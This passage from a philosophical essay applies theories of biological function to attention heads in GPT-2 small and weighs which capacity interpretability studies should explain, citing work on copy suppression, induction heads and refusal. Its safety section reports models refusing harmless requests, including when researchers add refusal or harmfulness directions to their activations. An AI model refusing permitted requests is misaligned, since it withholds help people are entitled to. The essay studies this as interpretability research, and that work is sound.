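Amundson and Lauder defend Cummins against a different set of examples. Critics have offered the "functions" of clouds in the water cycle, of moving plates in the earth's crust, and of the heart's mass in giving the body its weight. Amundson and Lauder reply that no scientist would bother with such analyses. They question whether plate movements are simpler than earthquakes, and they set body weight aside as a property without organization. The closest equivalent to body weight in a network is the length of the residual vector. They also agree with Millikan that, in our world, the things with interesting causal-role functions have a history of selection. That claim was easier to make in 1994 than it is now, because GPT-2 small has interesting causal-role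 functions and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether training gave it a history of selection.

### Organization into a mechanism

Craver proposes restricting Cummins's "systems" to mechanisms, which consist of entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce some change from starting conditions to end conditions. To state a part's function, one then has to say where it sits in the mechanism, when it acts, and how it interacts with the other parts. Paul Sheldon Davies defended a related restriction in *Norms of Nature* (2001), which limits functions of this kind to the parts of hierarchically organized systems. *Functions and Causal Roles* treats the two as one theory, the mechanistic version of the causal-role account.

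To make "organization" precise, Craver borrows four conditions from William Wimsatt. A property of a whole is a mere aggregate if

- it stays the same when one rearranges the parts or substitutes them for one another,
- it changes only in amount when one adds or removes parts,
- it survives taking the parts away from each other and putting them back together, and
- no cooperation or inhibition among the parts makes a difference to it.

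The volume of a glass of gin is an aggregate in this sense. The circulatory system's delivery of oxygen is not, since the heart, which pumps blood, can't be swapped with a kidney, which filters it. Craver points out that scientists also remove, move and swap parts to find out what role a part plays. In a neural network, ablation is the equivalent of removal.

The heat a chip gives off when running GPT-2 small is an aggregate of what the network's parts contribute. All 144 heads have the same dimensions and go through the same arithmetic whatever their weights are, so if one head took another's place, the chip would get about as hot as before. Vector length is nearly as aggregative. With the heads' outputs held fixed, the order in which the network adds them makes no difference to the total. Length isn't a perfect aggregate, because the middle term in the formula allows outputs to reinforce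 or partly cancel each other, but this interaction involves very little organization.

The claim that the Name Movers copy names does pass, because these heads depend on earlier ones. The S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8, the Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If the S-Inhibition Heads were in layer 11, they could not affect the Name Movers. The suppression claim about head 10.7 also passes, because that head depends on earlier heads in much the same way.

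A researcher could defend the length claim by changing the containing capacity to the regulation of confidence. The divisor $\sigma$ in the rescaling step grows with the length of the vector being rescaled, so a head that writes a long vector in a direction to which the logits don't respond would shrink every logit difference and make the network less confident. If an analysis found that heads did this only on prompts where the network was likely to be wrong, lengthening the vector would be a step in regulating confidence. Until someone provides that analysis for a given head, the claim that the head "helps the network have large activations" should fail.

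Craver also requires more of a functional claim that meets his restriction. One can describe the heart as distributing oxygen and calories, pumping blood through the circulatory system, expelling blood, or contracting. Each description mentions less of the heart's surroundings than the one before, and only contracting is something the heart does alone. Craver notices that Cummins's summary of his own view leaves unclear whether a part's function is its isolated capacity or the role of that capacity in the larger system. He wants both described, along with the smaller mechanism by which the part does what it does.

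Described in isolation, head 9.9 copies the token it attends to. Its role in context is to put "Mary" into the output after other heads have turned its attention away from "John". The smaller mechanism consists of the weights that turn the stored code for a name into a higher logit for that name. Knowing only the isolated description is like knowing that spark plugs make sparks (Craver's example) but not what the sparks do in an engine.

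The main objection is that a mechanism can produce something bad. Craver accepts this and writes that heart disease and high blood pressure have mechanisms that span several levels. He also allows that the heart's noise and heat, which don't matter to circulation, may matter to other mechanisms, such as those for diagnosis or regulating temperature. So even the claim that head 9.9 has the function of producing heat might be accepted if somebody analyzed the machine's cooling system, although every other head would then have the same function.

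Garson thinks biologists usually mean something stricter by "mechanism". A dolphin's fin can get it caught in a net, but nobody calls the fin a mechanism for getting caught. The autoimmune disease myasthenia gravis can cause paralysis by damaging the receptors through which nerves make muscles contract. Those receptors are mechanisms for contraction, and paralysis results when something stops them from performing that function.

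Garson's sense of "mechanism" seems to fit how biologists talk, but it can't repair the mechanism test. In his sense, something is a mechanism for an activity only if the activity is its function, so using that sense to decide what has a function would be circular. Garson draws this conclusion himself when he recommends combining his notion of mechanism with a more restrictive theory of function than Cummins's.

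### Contribution to a goal

In one such theory, Christopher Boorse's as summarized by Garson, a trait's function is its statistically typical contribution to a goal of the biological system that contains it. Gualtiero Piccinini developed a similar view with Corey Maley and Garson. In *Teleological Functions*, he describes a function as a regular contribution to the goals of organisms. This excludes the liver's "function" of accommodating flukes, since dying of parasites isn't an organism's goal. Piccinini points out that one can find out what a part contributes to a goal without knowing its history, and that the account covers artifacts, allows for malfunction and addresses the rate at which a part should work.

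Cummins had argued in 1975 that no restriction of this general kind would succeed. If a part's function is whatever helps the whole work properly, we need to know the function of the whole, because working properly means performing one's functions. For a single-celled animal, the question of its function either has no answer or leads to a larger system, whose function we would then need to know. If we instead choose an outcome such as the organism's survival, without calling it a function, then the sex organs of some salmon have no function, because using them kills the fish. Choosing the survival of the species gives better results, but Cummins objects that this only identifies which effects evolutionary biologists call functions and doesn't explain why they call them that.

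Boorse responds that a system can have a goal without having a function. A goal-directed system tends toward some outcome and adjusts its behavior when something interferes, and one can observe this before knowing what any of its parts are for.

Piccinini credits Elselijn Kingma with pointing out another problem with the restriction. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because the organism is running hard, or because poison has paralyzed the stomach. In both cases the stomach contributes nothing to the organism's goals, but only the poisoned one is malfunctioning. Piccinini responds that failing to perform a needed function is a malfunction only if no trade-off explains the failure. When someone runs, the body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles because it can't supply both fully.

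Low next-token loss, the obvious candidate for a goal in GPT-2 small, is a goal of training. When someone runs the finished network, nothing computes a loss and the weights stay fixed, so a wrong prediction has no consequences for the network. On Boorse's notion of a goal, the test is whether the network adjusts to interference. The Backup Name Movers, which take over when the Name Mover heads are knocked out, are some evidence that it does. But a well-built bridge also stays up when one of its struts fails, and few people would say that the bridge has a goal.

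Piccinini's definition refers to the goals of organisms, so the network doesn't need goals of its own, and an artifact presumably gets its functions from the people who make or use it. But these people want different things. OpenAI wanted a model that predicts text, a novelist may want surprising sentences, and a researcher who collects the model's mistakes may value head 10.7. Because people can want nearly anything, some of the liberality returns. For example, if somebody regularly heats a greenhouse with a rack of chips, the heat claim satisfies the definition.

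The copying claim passes whether the goal is low loss or what most users want. The length claim fails unless longer vectors help the network predict text. The suppression claim fails as worded, because training doesn't aim at getting names wrong and hardly anyone wants that. Measurement could show that head 10.7 does something useful on other text, but the claim would then need a different containing capacity.

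Piccinini's point about trade-offs also applies to attention heads. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention given to one token is unavailable to the others. If head 9.9 gives no attention to "Mary" on some prompt because it is attending to a token that matters more there, it isn't malfunctioning, even if it contributes nothing to the goal of producing the right name.

### A history of selection

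Other philosophers keep Cummins's causal roles but also require a history of selection for the effect in question. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, agrees with Cummins that functional analysis should explain what a system can do now. But he counts an activity as a function of a structure only if the structure's performing it helped cause its ability to do so. The heart limits our lifespan, since its arteries gradually clog, but this is not one of its functions because no heart owes its structure to that effect.

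Cummins argued that what a heart does can't explain why it is there. McClamrock thinks Cummins confuses a particular heart with hearts as a type. The pumping of your heart didn't produce your heart, but the pumping of earlier hearts is part of why animals still have hearts.

- If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, it would still be a function of their wings, because what matters is its past contribution.
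- Removing harmful fat is no function of adrenaline, since obesity was probably not a major killer while our ancestors were evolving.
- Glacial action made a bowl-like hollow in a stone, and people use it to hold holy water. That use doesn't explain the hollow, but it does explain why the stone has its place in their rituals.

Several of the proposed restrictions appeal to evolution. Griffiths looks for a trait's causal role in the fitness of its ancestors. In Philip Kitcher's *Function and Design* (1993), selection can act on the whole organism, and a part's function is what it contributes to the organism's response to selection pressures. Predrag Šustar (2007) proposed restricting causal-role functions by phylogeny, a species' line of descent.

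The usual objection is practical. Amundson and Lauder say that biologists who study the design of organisms find it virtually impossible to establish how selection acted on a particular structure. They can measure what a muscle does, but they can rarely show what it was selected for in the animal's ancestors. By contrast, a researcher who trains a network can save the weights at every stage, see when a head began to copy names, and repeat the training with different text. For networks, however, it is unclear whether training is a kind of selection.

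In its simplest form, training changes each weight $w$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the current sample of text and $\eta$ is a small step size. Weights don't reproduce, and the rule doesn't pick a winner from a set of rivals. It responds to what a slight change in $w$ *would* do to the loss, whereas natural selection depends on how actual variants fared. Those are good reasons for doubting that training is selection.

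But McClamrock's constraint requires neither copying nor rivals. He even remarks that in learning or training, the function of a structure might affect that same structure. For an attention head one can see how this works. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention to position $j$, and $v_j$ the vector that it would write if it attended only to that position. The head's output is $h=\sum_j a_j v_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot v_j$$

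Training therefore favors attention to position $j$ over other positions to the extent that what the head *already* writes from there would lower the loss. If the head copies names a little, training makes it attend to names more where that lowers the loss. The more it attends to names, the more strongly training acts on how well it copies them. So the head's earlier copying helped cause its present ability to copy.

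Garson defends a stricter theory in *Functions and Populations*, on which an activity is a function if it caused a trait to reproduce or persist better than others in a population. He includes persistence because neurons don't reproduce, yet some outlast others because of what they do. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function, so Garson requires that the members of a population affect one another's chances of reproducing or persisting. Critics responded with examples of rocks that seem to meet this requirement. Neander suggested a pile of rocks that grind against one another, Schulte a rockfall, and Conley a rock tumbler. Garson concedes that Schulte's criticism calls for a substantial revision of the theory.

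Attention heads don't satisfy even the basic idea, because GPT-2 small has as many heads after training as before, and none has outlasted another. Individual weights come closer. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by an amount proportional to the weight. If training settles down, the two influences balance, so that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\lambda w$$

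where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. A weight then stays away from zero only if shrinking it would raise the loss. The weights also affect one another's chances, since the derivative for one depends on the values of the others. This looks a good deal like persistence in a population. Unfortunately, so does a rock tumbler.

Conley prefers to keep the copying requirement and use Millikan's idea of a *derived* function, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. The brain may have a mechanism whose function is to produce certain kinds of synapse, and those synapses would then have derived functions. One could say the same of a training algorithm, whose designers intended it to produce weights that predict text. That avoids the question about populations, but it gives every component the same general function of helping to predict text, so it doesn't identify which of a head's effects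 are its functions.

The copying claim probably satisfies McClamrock's constraint, but only in a broad form. Training would have favored copying names wherever this helped predict ordinary text, and very little ordinary text looks like Wang and colleagues' 15 templates. This history would therefore support a general function of copying names, rather than one specific to IOI prompts. The heat claim fails because the loss contains no term for temperature. Without evidence from training, the length claim fails too, since longer vectors might be a by-product. The suppression claim fails as worded because, if training preserved head 10.7 for one of its effects, that effect presumably lowered the loss, and errors on IOI prompts would be a side effect.

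### The interests of researchers

Another restriction appeals to the interests of researchers rather than to the system's goals or history. On this version, a part's function is its contribution to something about the whole that interests a research community. Garson attributes the view to Cummins, Craver and Davies, as well as to Valerie Hardcastle, who defends what she calls a pragmatic approach to functions. This restriction excludes some of the sillier examples, since no research community is trying to explain why GPT-2 small doesn't write that John gave a drink to Tuesday.

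Garson objects that a test based on researchers' interests restricts almost nothing. If researchers are interested in how myasthenia gravis paralyzes people, they are entitled to say that a function of the receptor is to cause paralysis. Researchers have good reason to be interested in diseases, so the test will regularly count the effects of diseases as functions.

All four of our claims pass this test or easily could. Interpretability researchers study both correct answers and errors, engineers who want to store activations in fewer bits have to deal with large ones, and data center operators care about heat. The test also has the odd result that a head can gain a function when researchers start studying it, although nothing in the network has changed. A defender could reply that the head contributed to the capacity all along and that the researchers' interest only made the contribution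 worth mentioning, but then the interest adds nothing to what Cummins's definition already required.

Garson himself supplies a better reply in a parenthesis, where he grants that once a community has assigned a function to the whole system, there are substantive constraints on the functions it can assign to the parts. For example, a researcher who chooses to study IOI does not also get to decide whether head 9.9 contributes to it. Garson's complaint is about the top of the hierarchy, where researchers choose a capacity to study. Craver later made this dependence on a chosen perspective an explicit part of his view.

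### Keeping a minimal notion beside a stronger one

Pluralists think the search for a single correct restriction is a mistake. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993) accepts both causal-role and selected-effect functions, which belong to different explanatory projects. Neander distinguishes a minimal notion of function from a "proper" one. As Garson explains her distinction, the minimal notion covers the activities that a thing's structure makes possible, without separating functions from side effects or malfunctions. In this minimal sense, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend hasn't malfunctioned, because its structure has changed and so have the activities it makes possible.

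Anatomists use an even more liberal notion of function than Cummins's. Amundson and Lauder cite Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert (1965), for whom the functions of a feature are all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form, including those the animal never uses. They recommend studying a muscle at 40% of its resting length even if it never shortens by more than 10% in the animal's life, because an unused property may become useful as the species evolves. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they test a head on sequences of random tokens, which rarely occur in ordinary text.

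Besides holding that the two accounts of function can coexist, Amundson and Lauder dispute Millikan and Neander's claim that only selected-effect functions can explain why a deformed heart that can't pump is still a heart. They reply that anatomists identify a heart by its tissue, its connections and its origin in the embryo, without asking what it is for. They add that if biologists meant only selected-effect functions by "function", they could say "adaptation" instead.

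The reply carries over to networks, where a part that has stopped doing what it did is even easier to identify. Head 9.9 has the same layer and index whether or not it copies anything. Matching parts between networks is harder. Biologists call two organs homologous if they descend from the same organ in a common ancestor, like a bat's wing and a human arm, and analogous if they only do similar work, like the wings of a bird and an insect. Head 9.9 in a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small is homologous to the original. A name-copying head in a network trained from different random weights is at best analogous. "Name Mover" therefore groups heads by what they do, as "wing" groups organs.

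Pluralism is a weak restriction. All four claims pass under the minimal notion, and whether they pass under the stronger one depends on which theory of goals or selection one adopts. Pluralism does require a researcher to say which notion she is using. *Functions and Causal Roles* argues that both notions occur within the same field, so we can't assume that evolutionary biologists mean selected effects and everyone else means causal roles. The wording sometimes shows which notion is meant. Anyone who calls a head broken, or says what it is *supposed* to do, has gone beyond the minimal notion and needs evidence about goals or history.

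### Verdicts on the four claims

| Test | Copying | Length | Suppression | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's three measures | Passes, if the activity is copying the attended name | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Organization into a mechanism | Passes | Fails, unless it has a role such as regulating confidence | Passes | Fails, except perhaps in an analysis of cooling |
| Contribution to a goal | Passes for low loss and for most users | Fails, unless it helps prediction | Fails as worded | Fails, unless someone wants the heat |
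| History of selection | Probably passes McClamrock's constraint; disputed on Garson's theory | Fails without evidence from training | Fails as worded | Fails |
| Researchers' interests | Passes | Passes once someone studies large activations | Passes | Passes once someone studies heat |
| Pluralism | Passes in the minimal sense; stronger sense disputed | Passes in the minimal sense only | Passes in the minimal sense only | Passes in the minimal sense only |

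The tests of organization rule out the claims about length and heat, and researchers can apply them using only the finished network. But these tests can't separate copying from suppression. Saying that head 9.9 works as it should while head 10.7 interferes requires an assumption about what the network is for or how it came to be as it is, and no patching experiment on the finished network can justify that assumption.

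## Choosing the capacity: next-token loss, a task or a safety property

The claim that head 10.7 helps GPT-2 small get names wrong failed the goal and selection tests as worded, but it might pass with a different containing capacity. Interpretability researchers take the containing capacity from the loss that training reduced, a task that somebody designed, or a property that people want a model to have, such as safety. They seldom present this as a choice, but they choose the loss when they ablate heads and measure the damage on web text, a task when they write prompt templates, and a safety property when they count refusals. In each case, they may do so only because earlier studies did.

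### Three kinds of containing capacity

Next-token loss is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the token that comes next. Pretraining a language model means adjusting it to reduce this loss on large amounts of text, and GPT-2 small had no other training. A researcher who explains how the network keeps its loss low therefore doesn't have to decide which of its abilities are worth explaining.

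The drawback is that the loss averages over everything. If predictions of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the total, then ablating a head changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta L_k$$

Suppose a head matters for only one kind of sentence, which accounts for one prediction in 10,000, and that ablating the head raises the loss on those predictions by 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The probability of the right token then falls to about a seventh of what it was, but the overall loss rises by only 0.0002. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues measured a loss of about 3.05 for GPT-2 small on web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). This increase would be easy to miss against a loss of that size, even though the head is very important for those sentences.

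Anyone who chooses next-token loss must also choose which text to average it over. Next-token loss is a less natural choice for chat models, since developers train them further with other aims, such as getting them to refuse harmful requests.

A task defines a capacity more sharply than next-token loss does. An indirect object identification (IOI) prompt has one right answer and an obvious wrong one, and a researcher can write thousands more like it. But a person decided what belongs to the task, and nothing in GPT-2 small's training separated IOI sentences from other sentences with names in them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the tasks in circuit studies as human-defined concepts that researchers represent with a dataset rather than specify formally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests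 that learning the division into tasks might be better than selecting a task first.

People often most want to know about safety properties, but researchers have to measure these through proxies, such as the share of answers that a classifier labels harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these answers, 40.0% were genuine refusals, in which the model rejected the task or offered a safe alternative. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For larger models, genuine refusal was the largest category in every language. If an attention head in one of the smaller models helps it write Hindi, ablating the head could reduce the number of harmful answers, and a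 researcher who counted only those would conclude that the head's function is to help the model do harm.

### A head that hurts on IOI and helps on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues studied what head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) does outside the IOI task. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", which is already in the prompt. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

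They tested the idea on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, by replacing the head's output with its average. The 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its loss-reducing effect. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met their criterion for copy suppression, which was that some token from the text was among the network's ten most likely predictions at that stage, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

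The head's weights also indicate copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell furthest. They also calculated what the head would attend to if the network were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was an earlier occurrence of the same token. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the network's output remained.

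The 76.9% figure for copy suppression comes from comparing the network's output distributions with and without the intervention, so it includes every change the head makes, not just the helpful ones. The capacity it concerns is therefore producing the predictions that GPT-2 small in fact produces. When the capacity is instead keeping average loss low, the corresponding figure was 82%.

A short calculation shows why the head looks harmful on one capacity and useful on another. Take all the contexts in which the network, without the head, would give a repeated token probability $p$, and let $q$ be how often that token really does come next. If the head lowers the token's logit by $\delta$, the average loss changes by

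$$\Delta L = q\,\delta + \ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}\right)$$

The first term is the increase in loss from cases where the token was right. The second is always negative, because lowering one logit raises the probability of every other token. With $p = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the loss falls by 0.07 if the token is right 40% of the time and rises by 0.23 if it is always right. For small $\delta$ the change is roughly $(q-p)\,\delta$, so suppression lowers the loss where the network is overconfident that a token will repeat.

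On IOI prompts, $q$ is 1 for "Mary", because Wang and colleagues built the prompts that way. Lowering the logit of "Mary" can therefore only make the prediction worse, whatever $p$ is. In ordinary text $q$ varies, and McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the network's overconfidence there. So the head does badly on IOI partly because it is tested only where the repeated token is the right answer.

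This gives the suppression claim the containing capacity it lacked. The claim is now that head 10.7 lowers the logits of tokens that the earlier layers are about to copy, and so helps GPT-2 small keep its loss low. This passes the goal test if low loss is the goal, but it is less clear that it passes a selection test. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form, and warn that the reason a head formed may differ from the way it now reduces the loss.

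The claim is also only true on average. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 does harm on almost as many predictions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and head 9.5 has one on the majority even though its average effect is beneficial. Anyone who samples a few sentences to see what such a head is for could easily misjudge whether it helps or harms on average.

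Head 10.7 may keep the same function in IOI and ordinary text. *Context and Neural Function* (2024), which is about brains, distinguishes being competent to perform a function from performing it, and argues that a part can keep the competence across a range of contexts. The head seems to have the same ability to suppress copies in both settings, but suppressing the copy helps in only one of them. In Cummins's terms, $\varphi$ stays the same while $\psi$ changes.

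The copy-suppression description is still more useful. From it, a reader can work out that the head will oppose "Mary" on an IOI prompt once the Name Movers have promoted that name. If they knew only that the head opposes the right answer on IOI prompts, they would expect it to make ordinary predictions worse, which on average it doesn't.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to do better because of what it has already read in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, noted that researchers understood this in two ways. Some studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model must do the next one. Others studied how loss falls as the model gets further into a text. Olsson and colleagues chose the second approach because it is more general and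 doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they admitted that it fails to isolate specific behaviors. They scored in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and at the 50th. They picked these positions "somewhat arbitrarily" but reported that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

By this score, models with more than one layer acquire most of their in-context learning in a short period early in training. Before this period, the loss is less than 0.15 nats lower at token 500 than at token 50. Afterwards it is about 0.4 nats lower, so the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. Induction heads form during the same period. Ablating them greatly reduced this difference in loss in small models, and removed almost all of it in those without MLP blocks.

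Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models too, but they had no ablations for their full-scale models and called their evidence for those models correlational.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and came to a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

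The two groups must be compared carefully because their scores are correlated. Few heads are in the top 2% for both scores (in seven of the 12 models, none are), but a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90% of the other heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without allowing for this, few-shot accuracy dropped more than when they ablated random heads. So they repeated the ablations, sparing any head in the top 2% for the other score. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used.

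| Containing capacity | Ablating induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Ablating FV heads, sparing the top induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | About as harmful as ablating random heads, in models with over a billion parameters | Large drop, which grows with the size of the model |
| Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 | Larger effect of the two in models with over 345 million parameters | Smaller effect of the two, though the gap narrows as models grow |

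FV heads get the credit if the capacity is few-shot accuracy, and induction heads get it if the capacity is the loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for their disagreement with earlier work. They also cite the correlation between the two kinds of head and the small size of the models in earlier studies. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

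Their comparison isn't quite even, though. They picked the FV heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and the induction heads for where they attend in repeated random sequences, so we should expect the FV heads to do better on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt guarded against the simplest version of this problem by selecting heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another, but both sets consist of few-shot tasks. The loss-difference results are harder to dismiss this way, because the induction heads did better on that measure without having been selected for their effect on anything.

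One problem with the loss difference is that making the network worse at token 50 can increase it. A network with losses of 4.0 and 3.6 at the two positions gets the same score as one with losses of 3.0 and 2.6, which is a much better model. Olsson and colleagues make the related point that a constant score doesn't show that the mechanisms stayed the same, since the loss at token 50 keeps improving during training. So the score measures how much a network gains from the later context, and a head can contribute to that gain without reducing the network's overall loss much.

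*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "in-context learning" for a third capacity, learning to predict synthetic token sequences within a prompt. When all induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did badly but stayed above it. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's because the studies tested different capacities. They conflict only if "in-context learning" is treated as a single capacity, since these results then count in favor of induction heads being for it and Yin and Steinhardt's count against.

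The remaining substantive disagreement is over whether the same heads are responsible for general loss and for performance on specific tasks. Olsson and colleagues justified their measure partly on the grounds that the two correlate on average. That may be true across whole models even if different heads are responsible for each, and Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are good evidence that they often are different.

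### Recognizing harm and refusing

"Safety" can also cover more than one capacity. A model that refuses a harmful request seems both to recognize that the request is harmful and to decline it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether these capacities are separate inside three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The parts they studied were directions in the residual stream rather than attention heads. A direction is a pattern of numbers that can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

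The study examined activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting that chat models add after the request. The informative cases are those where the model misjudges, for example by refusing a harmless request. When it did so, the activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmless requests, but the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests that the model refuses. So the earlier position seems to carry information about whether the request is harmful, and the later one about whether the model will refuse.

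Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these activations. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding either direction to a model's activations can make the model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. A researcher who scored only refusals would conclude that the two directions do much the same thing.

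To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking the model whether the request could cause harm, which it had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

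This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since here it produced the opposite of a refusal. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment is weaker. Refusals tend to begin with words like "No", so adding the refusal direction might favor that answer regardless of how the model judged the request.

The distinction has practical uses. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads only the harmfulness information. On harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, it was right 100%, 78.5% and 91.6% of the time in the three models, compared with 84.4%, 50.0% and 50.0% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe prompts. Someone choosing which part of a model to monitor needs an account of how the model recognizes harm, because an account of how it refuses could lead them to the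 wrong part.

Research from 2026 mostly supports separating harm detection from refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in its late ones. The harm and refusal directions are nearly unrelated at every layer, which helps explain how the model can detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse unevenly across them. *HARC* (2026), however, finds that the similarity between the directions varies from layer to layer, so whether they count as separate depends partly on which layer is examined.

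*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal does not depend on the same information in all of them. In two, it seems to depend on harmfulness, though the evidence for one of these is only correlational. In a third, it depends on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth is unclear. A component that helps the third model refuse may therefore have little to do with harm itself, even if it scores well on a benchmark of harmful requests.

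Distinguishing two capacities may still not be enough. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes the capacity to generate harmful text from the capacities to refuse, to explain harm and to detect it, and reports that damage to generation can leave refusal intact and vice versa. Damage to the weights behind harmful generation also made models refuse when asked to explain or detect harm. Counting refusals would make these models look safer, although they had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

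A claim that a component is "for safety" doesn't specify which of the model's capacities the component contributes to. It could mean that the component helps the model recognize harmful requests, decline them, or produce less harmful text, and evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Whether a task is a capacity of the network

The terms "in-context learning" and "safety" each turned out to cover several capacities. The same could be true of the name of a task, even one as narrow as IOI. GPT-2 small reliably completes IOI prompts, so in a weak sense it has the capacity to do so. This sense isn't of much use, because it also covers capacities that a researcher has made up by combining separate ones.

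In one experiment, Rai and colleagues deliberately combined two tasks. Half the prompts required finding a sum, and half required identifying which object is in which box (entity binding). They ran a standard circuit-finding method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this mixture. They scored faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit matches the whole network and 0 means it does no better than the network with everything ablated.

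| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| A half-and-half mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone, so measuring its faithfulness doesn't reveal a problem. Its success comes from combining connections from the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% belong to both circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for entity binding, and 2% to neither.

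Cummins's definition allows the network to have a single capacity to add-or-look-in-boxes. But by his measure, the two halves have no organization beyond being in the same network, so analyzing them together explains nothing more than two separate analyses would.

Rai and colleagues examined whether ordinary tasks look like this inside a model. They wrote variants of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two in the IOI sentence, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. Each variant kept the relation between prompt and right answer that defines the task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it remained faithful on the others, in up to three models per task.

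| Task | Pairs of variants tested | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

IOI does badly here. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. Continuing a repeated sequence, the task that defines induction heads, does best.

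These results are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the word "transfer" might suggest. Rai and colleagues count a failure whenever the shortfall exceeds the noise they estimated, so some failures may be small. For pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in both directions, the median overlap still implies that about 62% of the connections in one circuit also appear in the other, compared with about 70% for pairs that transferred both ways. The failed pairs look more like variations on one mechanism than like two mechanisms as different as those for addition and entity binding. Some shortfalls were large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for naming the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

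The conclusion to draw from a failure depends on what we take a task to be. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, distinguishes two views. One is that a task is just what some mechanism does, or has the function of doing. If a network had two mechanisms for IOI, "IOI" would then name two tasks. The other view is that a task consists of concrete situations that settle which responses are correct, whatever mechanism produces them. IOI would then be one task that the network does in two ways, as a person might find a word's meaning by remembering it or by looking it up.

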